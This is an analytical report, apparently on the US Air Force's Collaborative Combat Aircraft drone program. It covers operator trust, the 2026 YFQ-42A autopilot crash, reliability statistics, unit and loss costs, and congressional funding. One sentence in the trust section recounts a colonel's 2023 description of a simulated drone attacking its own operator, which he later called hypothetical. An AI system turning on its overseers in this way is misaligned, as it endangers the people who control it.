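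- an indicator of whether the aircraft was winning, losing or even, which pilots found useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were losing;
- an estimate of the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, which was hard to compute and would help only if it was reliable;
- a warning of hard turns to come, which did not fully work in time for the evaluation.

Taylor noted that a display that calibrates trust must sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the system. Such a display also depends on data from the company that made the autonomy software, and different systems do not supply equivalent data. That could be a problem whenever the Air Force changes a CCA's mission software, because a pilot who has learned the strengths and weaknesses of one company's software may have to start again with another's.

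Operators can also trust the software too much or too little. People tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose confidence when it makes a mistake, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). In a study of a system that steers fighters away from the ground, one pilot predicted that a single mistake would lead pilots to turn it off. For a CCA, too much trust is probably more dangerous when the operator is approving a shot, while too little would mostly waste the aircraft. In 2023, an Air Force colonel gave the public a reason for distrust when he described a simulated drone that attacked its operator, but he then said the case was hypothetical and nobody had run such a simulation.

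### The crash of 6 April 2026

CCA's worst known failure was a crash unrelated to tactics. On 6 April 2026 a General Atomics YFQ-42A went down shortly after taking off from the company's airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The Air Force and the company jointly traced the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft," according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Engineers changed the software, and technical authorities approved the changes. Flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*.

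An autopilot needs values for the aircraft's weight and center of gravity, both of which change with the fuel and weapons it carries. A heavier aircraft needs more lift to make the same turn, and the position of its center of gravity affects how sharply the nose responds to the controls.

The faulty autopilot was new and had made "like 43 flights," according to David Alexander, who runs General Atomics' aircraft business (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). He said the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, but that autopilot flies long-endurance drones that do not maneuver hard. A fighter has to turn sharply without overstressing its airframe, so General Atomics designed another autopilot for CCA that limits each command and adjusts the limits with speed.

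The new autopilot uses a method called nonlinear inversion. Such a controller generally starts with the desired motion and uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that should produce it. If the model has the wrong weight or center of gravity, those movements can be wrong too. General Atomics did not explain in its announcement how the miscalculation arose or exactly how it brought the aircraft down.

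Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out in *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* that the autopilot is part of the flight autonomy, which is separate from the mission software that Collins and Shield AI were developing. The crash is therefore not evidence that an AI pilot makes bad decisions. But it is troubling because the Air Force's plan to update the mission software quickly depends on flight autonomy that it can leave unchanged, and that layer failed on the YFQ-42A.

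### How many flights would be enough?

Going by Alexander's figure, the loss rate was 2.3 percent, or one in 43 flights, but 43 flights are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.06 percent to 12 percent, or from one loss in about 1,700 flights to one in eight.

Showing that the aircraft is safe would take far more flying. If the chance of a loss on each flight is *p*, the chance of completing *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a loss rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to 5 percent after about 3,000 flights, so the Air Force would need about that many flights without a loss to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. If it lost one aircraft, it would need about 4,700 flights in total.

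This calculation is only an illustration. Alexander was speaking in June, so his approximate count may include flights after the repair. The flights were not all alike, and the repair should have removed the fault that caused the loss. But every substantial change to the software makes the earlier flights weaker evidence about the current version. The calculation covers only whether the aircraft returns, and a commander also needs to know whether it can win.

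A fleet of 150 aircraft could reach 3,000 flights if each flew 20 times. However, the Air Force plans to do CCA training virtually and fly the aircraft less, according to the Congressional Research Service. That should save money, but evidence about reliability will build up more slowly.

Javorsek had made a similar complaint in 2022. Developers of self-driving cars had tested them on the road for 20 years and hundreds of millions of miles, with people ready to take over, while air combat autonomy had one test aircraft and "very few" flight hours. He cited an estimate that it would take 275 million miles of driving to show that a self-driving car is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. He wanted the Air Force to turn whole squadrons of crewed aircraft into test aircraft and to count the hours between the times a pilot had to step in. VENOM follows that advice on a small scale. Simulation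 can supply many more trials, but Javorsek warned testers to expect differences from reality, and the X-62A team later found some.

### Did the Air Force order production too early?

Col. Timothy Helfrich said the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk," in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. This approach makes sense because a test crash with nobody aboard does fairly little harm and can reveal a fault that could do much more harm in a war. Having two suppliers also helped, because the Air Force kept flying Anduril's YFQ-44A while the General Atomics jet was grounded.

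But taking risks in testing protects operational units only if the tests find faults before those units depend on the aircraft, and the production order came only four weeks after the YFQ-42A returned to flight. Helfrich also said the program had "pushed the envelope," yet a wrong weight calculation shortly after takeoff looks more like a basic error than the result of a daring test.

The early order is easier to defend for software than for the airframe. Engineers can load a corrected autopilot onto every aircraft, but fixing a weak wing or engine part may mean rebuilding jets the Air Force has already paid for. A software fault is still an operational risk if it first appears after a squadron has started to rely on the aircraft.

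Independent auditors have published little about CCA itself. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has individual entries for 12 Air Force programs but none for CCA. GAO did report a general problem with rapid weapons programs. Of the 40 that entered one fast-track process between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology. GAO recommended that such programs start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. This advice supports the objection to buying early, but it does not show that CCA has the same problem.

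The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, has no entry for CCA among its Air Force programs, which is unsurprising because the first prototype flew only about a month before the fiscal year ended. The report's results for other weapons are a reason for caution. Testers had enough data to judge the combat effectiveness of 11 systems and found four effective, four partly effective and three ineffective. Of the 13 systems they judged for suitability, which includes reliability and availability, only three passed. Those systems differ greatly from CCA, but the results show that independent testers often find serious problems in new equipment.

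### Trials by the people who will use it

The Experimental Operations Unit has provided a different kind of evidence. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* reports that during the Edwards exercise of April 2026, the unit's members flew the YFQ-44A daily, carried out inspections, loaded and unloaded weapons, and worked with the data after each flight. Helfrich said afterward, in the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, that an "85% solution" in a fighter's hands today was better than a perfect one that never arrived. That is reasonable if the missing 15 percent is extra features, but not if it is reliability.

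The unit later took CCA to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for several days. It flew with crewed aircraft in the area, ran simulated combat scenarios and practiced operating from dispersed locations, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Independent testers from the Air Force's own operational test center observed the exercise under a new, faster process that involved them earlier than usual. The center's commander said such events could supply data for fielding decisions well before the normal process would.

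The published accounts of both exercises omit the figures needed to estimate reliability, such as the numbers of sorties planned and completed, faults, and operator interventions. Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that a larger exercise, Emerald Flag, was due to give the Air Force a new chance to test CCA with crewed aircraft. The Air Force does not appear to have released any performance results from it.

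## Are the aircraft cheap enough to buy in large numbers and to lose?

A commander can accept an aircraft that sometimes fails, or that enemies often shoot down, if the Air Force can afford to replace it. Officials call the goal "affordable mass," meaning large numbers of moderately capable aircraft to back up a few highly capable ones.

This idea appeals because each new generation of US fighter costs far more than the one before, a trend that Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, described in 1985. In their CSIS paper, Allen and Goldston put the average rise since the Wright brothers at more than tenfold every 20 years, or about 12 percent a year. At that rate, if the fighter budget grew by 3 percent a year, the Air Force could buy fewer than a fifth as many after 20 years. Kendall said in 2023 that the crewed fighter after the F-35 would cost "multiple hundreds of millions" of dollars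 each.

Leaving out the pilot saves the cost and weight of the cockpit, but an uncrewed aircraft still needs an engine, radios, sensors and weapons. The Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, can cost $130 million or more, mostly because of its elaborate sensors and the small number built. Building the aircraft for a shorter life may save more, because an engine that must last a few months costs less than one that must last 50 years.

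### From $3 million to just under $30 million

The Air Force Research Laboratory's program for low-cost drones, which preceded Skyborg, aimed for a price of $3 million. Doug Meador, its deputy manager, said in 2020 that the Air Force's cost models predicted an aircraft's price largely from its weight, so the only way to lower a design's estimated price was to make it lighter. His team hoped to reduce the price per pound by using commercial manufacturing methods. It set the price first and then tried to get the most performance for that amount.

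By 2024 Kendall was estimating that each CCA would cost $25–30 million, about the price of a Reaper. The House tried to restore the $3 million target in its version of the 2024 defense authorization bill, and Kendall strongly opposed it. Senators complained in a draft bill that the Air Force was not prioritizing useful, low-priced aircraft that would arrive soon enough to meet the threat from China.

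Much of the increase probably reflects a more ambitious aircraft. A CCA has to keep up with a fighter, carry medium-range missiles and fly far enough to be useful in the Pacific. More range takes more fuel, which requires a bigger airframe and a stronger engine, and good sensors are expensive on an aircraft of any size. Allen and Goldston accept that $25 million may be a fair price for a CCA with the right weapons and sensors, but they object to the Air Force settling for it before looking for easy savings. Kendall had a point, since a $3 million drone is of little use if it cannot reach the battle. But the Air Force has not shown publicly how much each improvement adds to the price, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase is waste.

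These aircraft could become more expensive, as the F-16 did. The Air Force's original estimate for that fighter was also $3 million, or about $23 million in today's money, but Slovakia's purchase of 14 newer ones came to roughly $57 million each.

In June 2026 Helfrich told reporters that the CCA's price was classified but met or beat the goal of one-third of an F-35's price, or less than roughly $30 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The dollar figure is more useful because the F-35's price varies by source. The Pentagon paid $80–110 million for each F-35 in the purchases that Allen and Goldston cite, and a third of that is $27–37 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its spending bill, lists $704 million for five extra F-35As. That is about $141 million each, a third of which is $47 million, though the sum may cover more than the aircraft.

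### What it costs to lose one

If an aircraft costs *C* and has a chance *p* of being lost on each sortie (one flight by one aircraft), losses cost an average of *p* × *C* per sortie. The table uses assumed loss rates because no CCA has fought in a war.

| Aircraft | Price | Chance of loss per sortie | Average cost of losses per sortie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at the original target price | $3 million | 5% | $150,000 |
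| Drone at about Kendall's price | $30 million | 5% | $1.5 million |
| Crewed fighter | $90 million | 1.7% | $1.5 million |
| Crewed fighter | $90 million | 5% | $4.5 million |

At these prices, losses cost less per sortie on average with a CCA than with the fighter, as long as the CCA is less than three times as likely to be shot down. If it takes two CCA sorties to do the work of one fighter sortie, that limit falls to one and a half times.

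A 5 percent loss rate would also use up the fleet quickly. If the Air Force had 150 CCAs and flew each once a day, it would lose about 77 in two weeks. Factories building 175 a year would replace about seven in that time. In a short war, then, the Air Force would have to fight mostly with the CCAs it already owned, and a low price would help mainly by letting it buy more beforehand.

The most important omission from this calculation is the pilot, who may die or be captured and whose replacement takes years to train. Counting the pilot strongly favors the CCA. The calculation also omits some expenses that count against it, since any missiles still aboard are lost when a CCA is shot down, and the Air Force must pay separately for mission-software licenses, bases and maintenance. CCAs may save the controlling fighter by letting its pilot stay farther from the enemy, but if the pilot has to fly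 close to keep the radio link working, the cost of the CCA's mission should include some of the risk to the fighter.

### The hoped-for savings on training and upkeep

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Air Force's plan to train virtually could also reduce maintenance, because software doesn't have to fly regularly to keep up its skills as fighter pilots do. Inside Unmanned Systems' *CCA Moves Force Multiplication & Affordable Mass Closer to Reality* quotes an Air Force official as saying that CCA units would need "an order of magnitude fewer personnel" than traditional squadrons. Over a fleet's lifetime, these savings could matter as much as a low purchase price.

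They are still forecasts, though. Harper (2026), in *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones*, reported that in October 2026 the Air Force was only starting to plan how to maintain the fleet. Even a jet in storage needs space, inspections and people who know how to get it ready. Fighter pilots will also need some practice with real CCAs. The Congressional Research Service has raised the difficulty of storing and transporting hundreds of large drones, and suggested that Congress could ask the Air Force for a report on its plans.

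### What Congress has paid for

In its fiscal 2025 budget request, the Air Force planned to spend $8.9 billion on CCA over five years, but Congress decides how much to provide each year.

| Fiscal year | Air Force request or plan for the year | What Congress has provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | First year of the $8.9 billion plan | $711.7 million in regular funding |
| 2026 | $804.4 million, including $678 million from a special budget law | The $678 million, plus about $170 million in regular funding |
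| 2027 | $2.58 billion | No full-year funding yet |

The special law was a reconciliation act that Republicans passed in 2025 without Democratic votes. It supplied most of CCA's $804.4 million for 2026. The rest was a regular request for $111.4 million for development and $15 million for procurement. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Defense Budget* (2026), which also counts spare parts, puts the regular request at about $180 million and the enacted amount at about $170 million.

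For 2027, the Air Force asked for $1.37 billion to develop CCAs, $996.5 million to buy them, and $150 million toward aircraft it would buy in 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. Congress seems willing to provide most of it. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the full request at $2.58 billion. It reports that the House voted to authorize $2.44 billion and that the Senate Armed Services Committee backed the full request. Authorization only permits the spending. The money comes from a separate appropriations bill, for which the House Appropriations Committee proposed $2.54 billion.

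None of these proposals had become law by early September. Hadley (2026), in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*, reports that Congress passed a stopgap that month extending 2026 spending levels through 11 December. Senate appropriators still had only a draft defense bill on 19 November, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*.

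The delay could hurt CCA more than most programs, because the stopgap does not repeat the reconciliation money. Based on the regular 2026 budget alone, CCA would receive money at a yearly rate of about $170 million, or 7 percent of what the Air Force requested for 2027. Hadley describes the same problem for the F-15EX fighter. The Air Force can spend any remaining reconciliation money until September 2029, but a long delay would make it harder to increase production.

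Even the full 2027 request includes only enough procurement money for around 40 aircraft at just under $25 million each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which notes that some of the money is for spare parts. Going from 150 aircraft to the 500 planned for 2032 would cost roughly $9–10.5 billion at $25–30 million each. Spread over two or three years, that is three to five times the 2027 procurement request each year. The Air Force will have to pay part of this earlier because it orders aircraft before they arrive, but procurement budgets still need to grow a great deal.

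The price of each aircraft also excludes development, on which the Air Force spent almost $1.91 billion between fiscal 2024 and April 2026. That spending adds nearly $13 million to the cost of each aircraft if the Air Force buys 150, but less than $4 million if it buys 500. Each aircraft in a small fleet would therefore cost much more than the official price.

### Would large numbers be worth having?

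Allen and Goldston support the case for buying many aircraft with wargames that David Ochmanek, a former Pentagon official now at the RAND research organization, ran for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The United States lost these simulated wars with China badly. The games are good evidence that the US military needs to change, but they do not show that buying CCAs would reverse the result.

The Mitchell Institute, whose parent association advocates for the Air Force, has run a wargame built around CCA. Players used large numbers of the drones to disrupt Chinese air defenses in a war over Taiwan. This is closer to the right test, and the tactic is plausible, but the designers of such games have to assume the drones' cost, range and survival rate, and skeptics dispute those assumptions.

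Lockheed Martin, for instance, doubts that aircraft without much stealth would survive well enough, and argues that stealth would prevent unacceptable losses in a long war. The company has an obvious interest, since it lost the first CCA competition and is now promoting a stealthy drone called Vectis, but the arithmetic on cost is sound. Inside Unmanned Systems notes that a loyal wingman will cost more than even a high-end surface-to-air missile. If the missile costs $3 million and the CCA $30 million, the enemy spends less than it destroys as long as it needs fewer than ten missiles for each CCA.

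Defenders have a limited number of missiles ready to fire, and any they use on a CCA are unavailable against a crewed fighter. Losing a $30 million drone to a $3 million missile could therefore be worthwhile if it opens the way for an important attack. It would be a bad trade if the defenders could reload easily, or could tell drones from fighters and save their best missiles for the fighters.

Britain canceled Project Mosquito, its attempt at a cheap wingman, reportedly because of cost and efficiency. Inside Unmanned Systems notes that "cheap" is relative when each aircraft costs millions of dollars and an air force wants 1,000 of them. At $30 million each, that fleet would cost $30 billion before upkeep.

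### Keeping the price down

Allen and Goldston worry most that the Air Force will gradually turn CCA into another expensive aircraft. Managers will keep getting chances to buy slightly better performance for slightly more money, and each addition may look sensible by itself. Gen. David Allvin, then the Air Force chief of staff, compared such extra requirements to Christmas tree ornaments. If Helfrich is right about the price, the Air Force has avoided this so far, but the exact figure is classified, so outsiders will find it harder to notice if the price gradually rises.

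They also complain that the Air Force has looked for savings mostly in lower performance and shorter life, and too little in more efficient manufacturing. They point to SpaceX, which spent about $400 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket and the smaller Falcon 1 that came before it. A standard government cost model later estimated that the Falcon 9 alone would have cost nearly $4 billion to develop under NASA's usual methods, and $1.7 billion under a more commercial approach. SpaceX did most of the manufacturing itself at one site, while the F-35 program has more than 1,900 suppliers in 48 states.

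The comparison shows that official estimates can be far too high. But CCA may not be able to copy all of SpaceX's methods, because the Air Force buys the aircraft and the mission software separately. Splitting a modest order between two aircraft makers also maintains competition but reduces the savings from a long production run. However, Anduril says it uses parts that suppliers already sell for other aircraft, which is the kind of saving Allen and Goldston want.

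It is too early to tell whether the second generation, Increment 2, will cost more or less than the first. Nine companies won early design contracts for it in December 2025, according to Breaking Defense. Up to six designs could move ahead, and the concept phase could end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*). The Air Force may put several into production at different levels of sophistication and price. A mix would let commanders send cheap drones on the most dangerous missions and keep costlier ones for work that needs better sensors or stealth. But each design would need its own development money, spare parts and production line, so the Air Force would have to buy enough of each to justify those costs.
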